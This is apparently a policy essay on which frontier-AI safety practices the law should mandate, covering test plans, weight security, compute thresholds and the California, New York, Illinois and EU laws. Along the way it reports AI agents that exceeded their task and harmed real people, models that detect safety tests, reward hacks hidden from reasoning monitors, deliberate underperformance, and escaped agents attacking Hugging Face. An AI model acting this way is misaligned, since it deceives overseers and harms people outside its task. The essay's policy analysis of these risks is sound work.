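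A regulator can't easily spot an incident that nobody reported, which is one reason to protect employees who speak up. Whistleblower protection costs a company little, so the cost test gives no strong reason to mandate it. It should still be part of the mandatory minimum, because employees can't rely on a promise that the company might withdraw as soon as they embarrass it, while a law gives them a claim in court.

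Security for model weights is expensive, and customers can't see it. It was also the commitment on which companies scored worst in Wang and colleagues' assessment of the White House pledges. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. Because the aim stays the same while the methods change as attackers improve, a law could require a level and let a company's engineers choose how to meet it. Inspectors could then hire people to attempt a break-in.

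Pre-release tests need a similar split. Almost everyone agrees that a developer should look for dangerous capabilities before it releases a model, and a regulator can check that it did. There is less agreement on which tests to run, and the methods for running them safely are still changing. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and began to redesign the tests. If a law had prescribed the earlier procedure, every developer would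 have had to use the same unsafe setup.

A law can leave the content of the tests open and still prevent a developer from cutting testing from six weeks to two. In that case, readers of the system card couldn't detect the shortcut because they didn't know the original plan. Lawmakers could require a developer to file its test plan with a regulator before training ends, then report every test it dropped or shortened and why. Since 2005, many leading medical journals have similarly refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. The developer could still change the plan for a good reason, but the regulator would know about the change.

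Thresholds for stopping are harder to mandate because experts don't agree on which test results should make a developer halt. A legislature could set the threshold too low and stop harmless work, or too high and give official approval to dangerous work. But a developer left to choose the threshold has an incentive to set it too high, since stopping is the most expensive practice to follow when it applies. xAI's final framework left out limits from the draft that Grok 4 had already exceeded. A compromise would let each developer set its own threshold but require it to give notice and reasons before relaxing that threshold.

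### Models that suspect a test

An alignment assessment tests whether a model will act against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving users or disabling a monitor. Testers usually put the model in an invented situation where it could misbehave and watch what it does. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Small inconsistencies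 in the data or in the responses of simulated tools can reveal that it is a test.

The 96% figure doesn't by itself show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. If it suspected one almost as often in ordinary use, it would have little reason to act differently in the two settings. But an assessor can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will carry over to ordinary use. A legal requirement to pass a particular test would make this problem worse, because developers would have a reason to train on similar situations, which could teach models to recognise the test. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, might make a model more aware of evaluations.

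Test awareness is a smaller problem for capability tests, because a model can't fake a skill it doesn't have. But it could hide a skill by deliberately underperforming, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on this in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

For alignment, a sensible rule would require companies to do some assessment and publish the method, including how often the model seemed to suspect it was being tested. Even the companies have no settled target. Cheng (2026) noted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Anthropic's public roadmap of its highest-priority safety goals had no goal for alignment. The omission may be neglect, or perhaps nobody yet knows how to state a goal that a company could verifiably meet.

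### A sensible-looking rule that would backfire

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's experience in 2026 suggests that requiring developers to penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat would do harm.

A model rewarded for good results during training may learn reward hacks, which are tricks that earn the reward without doing the task, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program that failed it. In one small training run at Google, which was not part of any product, a penalty for hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

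With the penalty, open discussion of hacks, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. But in the passage of Google's safety report that Cheng quotes, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the true number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. An inspector who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

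In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence, though the evidence comes from a small run at one company. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this example as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

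Many safety researchers already held that view. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi argues that developers should train a model on its final output and never on the signals that reveal how it reached that output, because the model will learn to hide them. Should the law enforce this norm by banning penalties based on those signals?

A ban on exposing a model's written reasoning to the reward process would be hard to enforce, because a developer can break it without noticing. Anthropic found that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the written reasoning while it was training its Mythos model, and that the same error had affected two other models. An outsider would have had little chance of finding the error. Redwood Research blames inadequate processes, though it praises Anthropic for publishing the error.

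The ban could also become obsolete. OpenAI's Astra model was to use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). A ban that covered only written reasoning would miss any reasoning such a model does elsewhere. A duty to disclose any training pressure on the signals that monitors rely on would cover more cases and do little harm if experts changed their minds.

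### Four forms of rule

After deciding to mandate a practice, lawmakers still have to choose how to word the duty. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. A rule can require a plan, prescribe the steps the firm takes, or set a limit on the result. Broad principles, which Schuett and colleagues favour as a starting point, can apply at any stage. All of these forms leave firms some room to cut corners on safety.

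| Form | Example | Shortcut it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed steps | Run a named set of biology tests before release | Run those tests and drop all the others |
| Required outcome | The model must refuse 99% of requests on an official list | Train the model on requests like those on the list |
| Management-based rule | Write a risk plan, follow it and keep records | Write an undemanding plan |
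| Broad principle | Keep severe risks acceptably low | Interpret "acceptably" generously and defend it later |

Prescribed steps are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether the developer took them. They work well for reporting deadlines and legal protection for employees, but poorly for testing, because the knowledge behind any particular test quickly goes out of date.

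An outcome rule lets a firm choose its own methods. This works for pollution because an inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, but catastrophes are too rare to measure compliance this way. Suppose shortcuts raise a developer's annual chance of causing a disaster from 0.1% to 1%. The careless developer still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 99% for a careful developer. A clean record is very weak evidence that a developer is careful, so regulators have to use substitutes such as refusal rates, and developers can train their models to do well on those measures.

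Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules suit industries in which firms differ from one another and regulators can't easily measure results. Frontier AI fits this description well. Some evidence suggests that these rules can work. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied American states that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Many of these states did not require factories to carry out their plans, yet the rules were associated with a fall of nearly 30% in toxic releases. The effect seemed to last only about six years. One explanation for the fall is that planning helped managers find savings they had overlooked. A frontier developer that plans its safety work is less likely than a factory to find that the work pays for itself.

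Principles last longest. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability can't come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI, and such a principle would still make sense if models stopped reasoning in words. But a vague duty does less to end a race than a precise one. If one developer thinks the principle requires six weeks of tests and its rival thinks it requires two, both may be acting within the law, and the first still loses customers. Principles therefore need a regulator with the expertise to tell both companies which reading is right. Schuett and colleagues say governments should build up this expertise urgently. They expect the law to rely more on specific rules as that expertise grows and safety practices settle.

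Their recommendation also assumes that developers can cope with legal uncertainty and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The second assumption looks sound for alignment assessment but weaker for incident reporting, where a precise rule would go out of date slowly. A mixture is therefore likely to do better than any single form. It would set fixed steps for reporting, a required level of protection for weights, and a management-based rule for testing, with a principle to cover what the others miss.

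### Box-ticking and neglected work

Critics of mandates say that firms follow the letter of a rule and forget its purpose. Surgical checklists offer a good test of this objection. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports that the death rate after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to adopt checklists. Hospitals reported using them for nearly every operation, but *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found that the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

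Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate, so they had less to gain, and neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist. Still, the contrast suggests that reported compliance can reach almost 100% without much effect. This risk is greatest for practices whose value depends on how well people do them, such as red-teaming, where testers who don't want to find a fault usually won't. The risk is lower for incident reporting, because a report of a serious incident is useful even if the person filing it has little interest in the task.

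A related objection comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) is about workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores may get higher scores but less curious pupils, so it might do better to pay a flat salary.

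A mandate can make a careful developer less safe by taking time from other safety work. Suppose a safety team has 20 weeks to divide between standard tests and open-ended investigation, and a regulator can count only the tests. Suppose also that the harm avoided, in millions of dollars, is 10 times the sum of the square roots of the weeks spent on each, so that extra weeks on either task bring diminishing returns. The developer splits the time evenly and avoids about $63 million of harm. If a law then requires 18 weeks of standard tests and the company doesn't enlarge the team, only two weeks remain for investigation and the harm avoided falls to about $57 million.

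A careless developer that had spent one week on each task would improve from $20 million to $52 million under the same law. If the law required only 10 weeks of standard tests, the careless developer would reach $42 million and the careful one would stay at $63 million. The stricter floor avoids slightly more harm in total if there is one developer of each kind, but the looser floor avoids more if there are two careful developers for every careless one.

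A mandatory minimum does the least damage when it requires no more measured work than careful developers already do. The damage is also smaller when the tasks complement each other, for instance when a standard test turns up an odd result that investigators then follow up. Regulators can also make some of the hidden work more visible by asking developers what they investigated outside the standard tests.

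### Ceilings, lock-in and size

Developers may treat a legal minimum as all that anyone can ask of them, and do no more. Managers who once argued about how much testing was enough may ask only whether the company has complied. Liability law can limit this effect. In most American states, following a safety statute doesn't by itself prove that a company took reasonable care, so a developer that stops at the minimum may still lose a lawsuit. But competition discourages work beyond the minimum with or without a mandate, so the objection counts against a mandate only to the extent that the mandate itself makes developers do less than they otherwise would.

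*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma": a hasty response may entrench ineffective policies, but a delayed one may leave society exposed to serious risks. It recommends starting with laws that produce evidence. Under these laws, companies design their own practices and disclose the results, and the government checks their disclosures.

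Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to argue that early choices about design and governance shape a technology for a long time, so waiting is also a choice with lasting effects. They also want lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures, not just its value. For example, a law that covers models above a certain compute threshold might later need a different measure. An expiry date would force lawmakers to review the law, but it would also give lobbyists a fixed date on which to kill a useful rule.

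Large companies may capture the process, because they have the data and many of the experts and can steer a regulator towards rules that match what they already do. This is a practical worry because governments can consult few experts who have no link to a developer, past or future. By the time Carnegie published *Trust but Verify*, for example, one member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, though this doesn't show that either company influenced the report.

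Leaving practices to a regulator's judgement doesn't prevent regulatory capture. A regulator that judges each company's plan case by case may depend more on that company's goodwill than a regulator that enforces a short public list of requirements. A list that only describes what the leading companies already do wouldn't require them to change anything, but it could still stop them from dropping those practices under pressure.

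Paperwork burdens small firms most. A compliance programme that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50% at one with $10 million. Few companies that small train frontier models, so a well-placed threshold would exempt nearly all of them. But a small company that did build a dangerous model could do as much harm as a large one. Lawmakers could reasonably reduce its reporting duties, or help to pay for its tests, while still requiring it to secure the model's weights.

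### Is a floor too weak?

Some critics think that even a complete set of basic practices would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The tests for deciding which practices to mandate favour those that experts agree on and inspectors can check, while the worst risks may come from what nobody understands yet. A developer could report every incident, protect its employees, guard its weights and run all its tests, then release a model whose dangerous behaviour appears only when it detects no sign of being tested.

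Gan's model supports the same conclusion. In it, audits and extra safety spending reduce the risk far less than an unlimited common rule on speed does. Anyone who accepts that result has good reason to think the floor is far too little, and to fear that it will make politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

I think the critics are right that a floor isn't enough if the risk is anywhere near as high as Gan's main case assumes. But their argument supports adding to the floor, such as with a limit on speed, more than it supports leaving the floor out, since thieves can still copy weights from a developer that is moving slowly.

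The fifth sorting test also looks different when the possible harm is irreversible, because wrongly having no rule may do far more harm than having a mistaken one. A power to order a temporary halt for every developer at once does fairly well by that standard. In Gan's model, developers lose very little from a month's delay that binds everyone, so an unnecessary halt of that length would do them little harm. The public would also have to wait a month longer for any benefits from the models. Incident reports, test results and employees' warnings would supply much of the evidence a regulator would need to decide when to use this power.

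## What current laws require of frontier developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already require parts of such a floor. All four rely mainly on management-based rules, with a few fixed duties such as deadlines for reporting incidents. None specifies how long a developer must test a model or which tests it must run.

California acted first with S.B. 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the version she signed in March 2026 as closely tracking California's. By then, lawmakers had dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations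 (RAISE Act)*. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois S.B. 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵; the European Commission can add others |
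| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Same | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk summaries at release; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk summaries; report incidents; help pay for oversight | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | Test models; assess and reduce severe risks; secure the model; report serious incidents |
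| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

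The law firm Latham & Watkins reports the Illinois fines and dates. California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois developers will also have to publish their audit reports with sensitive parts removed, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. In New York, a new office inside the state's financial regulator will administer the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

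The European rules give the regulator more information. A company that signs the Code of Practice must send the AI Office its safety framework and, usually before release, a report on each model's risks. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test each model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

According to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026), the EU postponed several of the Act's deadlines in May 2026 but kept its framework for the most powerful models. The Commission could still enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

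None of the American laws sets minimum standards for every basic safety practice. S.B. 53 directly requires incident reports, a published framework and protection for some employees. It also requires developers to describe their approach to weight security, capability tests and stopping thresholds, but sets no minimum standards for these. A developer could lawfully publish and follow a weak plan for protecting its model weights.

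The protection for employees is strong but narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a safety tester can show that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

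### How a pledge becomes a duty

California's SB 53, as reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds the developer uses, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk from models that only its staff use. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it.

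S.B. 53 changes the consequences of breaking a promise. It requires a large developer to publish its risk summaries before or when it releases a frontier model. If the law had applied in 2025, and the companies and models had been above its thresholds, xAI would have broken it by releasing Grok 4 without a model card, and Google by publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's card three weeks late.

The law can also give developers a reason to leave specific numbers out of their frameworks. If one developer's framework promises six weeks of tests and its rival's promises "appropriate testing before release", and both test for only two weeks, the first has broken the law, while the second can argue that two weeks was appropriate.

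A developer can also change its framework before it cuts the tests. S.B. 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. If a rival will launch in two weeks, the developer could rewrite its framework today, launch alongside the rival, and publish the new wording about two weeks after the launch. A court might hold the developer to the published version in the meantime, but the act doesn't specify this.

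Some parts of the law have the opposite effect. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, so a developer can't leave out an awkward one, and the developer must publicly explain why it is weakening a promise. Under this duty alone, outsiders would have learned more in 2025, when Google DeepMind and xAI weakened parts of their frameworks without clearly explaining why. In Europe, the AI Office can object that a framework is too thin, whereas California's attorney general can only enforce what the state's law and the company's framework require. An Illinois auditor will likewise find little to check in a vague framework.

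No published study seems to have compared whether frameworks were more or less specific before S.B. 53 took effect than after. SaferAI's 2025 scores, which rewarded firm wording, would be a good baseline. So far there are only a few suggestive cases. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for S.B. 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from the voluntary policy.

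Separating voluntary commitments from the legally required document lets a company keep its boldest promises out of the text that the state can enforce. That may be harmless, or even useful if the company wouldn't otherwise make those promises. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause isn't good evidence that the law made its commitments vaguer, since the promise was in the voluntary document and Anthropic blamed competition for the change.

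Some people who dislike heavy regulation still support mandated transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A vague framework that a company must follow at least gives legislators a public starting point, and they could later require particular contents, such as a minimum notice period before a company relaxes a threshold.

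### An attack outside the reporting rules

S.B. 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

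A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These definitions are narrow enough that if thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt or one of the other definitions applied. The EU's Code asks signatories to report such a serious security breach within five days.

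The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents also fell outside the law. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. This fits the wording of the act. No injuries were reported and nothing suggests a billion dollars of damage, so only the definition about deception might have applied.

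Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a different reason. He said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both explanations could be true, in which case lowering the compute threshold alone would not have made OpenAI report the attack, because the definition of an incident would still have required injury, enormous damage or deception of a particular kind.

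The gap in S.B. 53's reporting rules affects the incentive to cut corners. The law removes the disadvantage of honestly reporting disasters, which a company could hardly hide anyway. The disadvantage remains for escapes and near misses, which are more common and which a regulator could learn from before anyone dies.

### Which models count

A compute threshold exempts companies that don't train the most powerful models. California's is 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is practical because a developer can work out how much computation a planned model will need before training starts, but can't measure the model's abilities until it exists. If a law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it.

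Compute has become a poorer guide to capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

Whether a model exceeds a legal compute threshold depends on what counts as training. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which is called pre-training, and then improve it with reinforcement learning and other methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators focus on pre-training, but California's S.B. 53 counts the compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training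 and 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning therefore has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above California's threshold, although neither stage would be on its own.

Anthropic's figure uses a similar count. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The models therefore seem to fall below California's threshold even under the law's broad definition. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement covers "most" models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute.

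A developer becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or started to train, one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to models above that threshold. If a company releases ten models in a year and only one is above the threshold, it must publish a risk summary for that one and report incidents that involve it. The law encourages incident reports for the other nine but doesn't require them. Anthropic publishes system cards for its smaller models anyway, but publishing them for models below the threshold is a voluntary norm, which a company can drop when a rival is about to launch.

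The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be subject to the EU's duties but not California's. Under the AI Act's recitals, computation used to generate synthetic training data also counts. This matters when a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a small one. California's definition mentions the small model's own training and changes to an earlier model, but doesn't clearly include the computation used to generate the data.

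*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to avoid a compute threshold, including fine-tuning an existing model and distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs. It also discusses inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. A model may do much better on hard problems if it can reason for longer, and none of that computation counts as training. S.B. 53 counts fine-tuning toward the total, but a developer could still keep training small and use more computation for inference.

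A sharp threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could trim it by a tenth and avoid the duties for that model, probably with little loss of ability. There is no public evidence that any company has done this. Anthropic's statement cites better algorithms instead, and the company has asked for a lower threshold. But an outsider would have difficulty detecting such trimming, because developers usually keep their training compute secret.

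California's revenue test creates a different gap. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could train a model above 10²⁶ operations without being a "large" frontier developer. It would have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would not need a safety framework. The act's civil fines apply only to large developers, so the start-up could not be fined even for failing to report an incident. New York's amendments moved towards the same gap by replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

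### Moving the threshold

Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported S.B. 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The lower threshold would also cover competitors that use similar amounts of computing power, so Anthropic's safety work would put it at less of a disadvantage.

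David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, opposes the lower figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that a federal bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that at the end of November he put leading models near 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure days later weakens that comparison for most Claude models, though other companies may well use more compute.

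Forecasts give some support to Sacks's worry about start-ups. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Not all of those models will be near the frontier by then. But lawmakers can avoid burdening small companies by combining a low compute threshold with a revenue or spending test, as the three states already do for their main duties.

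Neither threshold will remain useful if algorithms keep improving. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, only just above the lower threshold. A fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models, while growing budgets would push others of little concern above it. McCandlish wants regulators to consider compute, what models can do, and how much they speed up AI research. Kaplan discusses pre-training loss as a possible measure, since it shows how well a model predicts text, but notes that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

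California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model, but it can't make the change itself. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that, in American law, an agency can update a definition far more easily than a legislature can, but a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. EU law is more flexible, because the Commission can adjust the threshold and can designate a model below it if it judges the model risky enough.

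### Late releases in Europe

Opponents of mandates often say that mandates delay useful products. The most detailed evidence on this for frontier AI comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026. It compares when 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, dating from June 2018 to May 2026, reached Europe and the United States. About 11% were delayed or never released in the EU, and 7% in the UK.

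The researchers counted 68 cases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. They relied on public sources, so a company that blamed a regulator for its own lack of readiness might have misled them.

Data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them, so it is too early to tell whether the EU's safety mandates delay releases.

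The delays also shrank over time. Britain never had to wait for the model ranked most capable, and the EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. In the first five months of 2026, both markets got every public release without delay.

The study uses American release dates as its baseline, so it can't detect delays that affect every country equally. A developer that postponed a worldwide release by a month to meet a European requirement would show no delay. The delays the study can detect do little to slow a race, because the developer still wins American customers on launch day. They can deprive Europeans of a product without giving any developer more time for safety work.

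The costs of the American laws have not yet been measured, and two of the three laws have not taken effect. Complying with S.B. 53 should be fairly cheap for a company that already has a framework and publishes system cards, because the act lets a system card serve as the required report. Illinois adds the cost of an auditor, and New York will charge large developers for their own supervision. These sums are probably small compared with the invented figure of $100 million for a four-week head start in the earlier example.

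### One federal law or several state ones

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes it as an attempt to turn the regime of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, with some additions. The draft would also override, for three years after enactment, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In early December, nobody had formally introduced it in Congress, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

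President Trump had already tried to discourage state AI laws with a December 2025 executive order that threatened states' federal funding. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits this approach with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it didn't stop the three frontier laws.

Supporters of a single federal rule can point out that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Under several state laws, a developer may have to report the same incident to different offices on different deadlines, and each state could define a frontier model differently. Levi and colleagues warn of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. A federal agency would also have better access to classified information about threats such as bioweapons, and a federal rule would cover developers that avoid doing business in the stricter states.

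State laws on frontier safety are more alike than the word "patchwork" implies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model, with the same core template in California, New York and Illinois. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences between the New York and California laws minor but meaningful and stress how far the two have converged. A developer can usually satisfy all three states' laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty, which means the 72-hour incident-reporting deadline in New York and Illinois and the audit requirement in Illinois.

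For competition between developers, it matters more that rivals have the same duties than that those duties come from a single legislature. Any American company big enough to count as a large frontier developer will almost certainly have customers in California, New York and Illinois, so the three states' laws already work much like a common rule. A federal law would add the most if it required more than the state laws do. If it copied California's law and blocked the other two, it would remove Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit began.

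Three years is also a long time in this field. S.B. 53, the first American statute of its kind, was barely a year old when critics and supporters were discussing what it had missed. If pre-emption began in 2027, states could not fix such gaps until 2030, and developers would depend on Congress to do it. If the federal rule proves weak, though, a temporary override would do less lasting damage than a permanent one.

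S.B. 53 leaves room for a federal rule. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept incident reports made under a federal standard that is at least as strict. A national law could in turn leave room for state rules by setting a minimum that states may add to. That would preserve some of the patchwork of state laws, but it would prevent a weak federal compromise from undoing stronger state rules.

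### Two proposals in California

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that go well beyond S.B. 53. The state's attorney general supports both. Neither is law, and the legislative session doesn't begin in earnest until 4 January 2027, as White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

A.B. 1, the ASSURE Act, would station independent evaluators inside frontier companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Much like the embedded evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh suggest, they could see a developer's original test plan and notice cuts that outsiders can't see.

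According to *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of both bills, A.B. 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵, strengthen enforcement, and add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to the list of catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems in it.

S.B. 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is meant to slow frontier AI development. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms that would begin on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of its computing power that a "very large" developer can spend on frontier research and development. The second would make the developer wait for a set period after it last trained a model before using that model to automate such research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

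S.B. 27 defines a very large developer as a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill would therefore cover a rich start-up with no sales, to which most of S.B. 53 does not apply.

A cap on research computing is close to the common rule in Gan's model. S.B. 27 would also set a minimum for spending on safety and security, according to Mowshowitz. The developers in Gan's model responded to a higher safety share by racing harder, so a minimum for safety is likely to do more good if it is combined with a cap on speed.

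Because the cap is a percentage, it could weaken as a developer's total computing power grows. If the cap cut a developer's research share from 50% to 25%, but its total computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, research would return to its old level within six months. Under a 25% cap, a developer that expanded from 100 units of computing power to 140, mainly to serve more customers, could also raise its research from 25 units to 35. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes other parts of the bill but worries about caps set as a fraction of compute.

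The waiting period is meant to stop developers from using a new model to build the next one before anyone has examined it properly. During the wait, a developer could still train and evaluate the model, use it for safety and security, or sell it to customers, so it could still launch after two weeks of tests instead of six.

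## Detection and penalties

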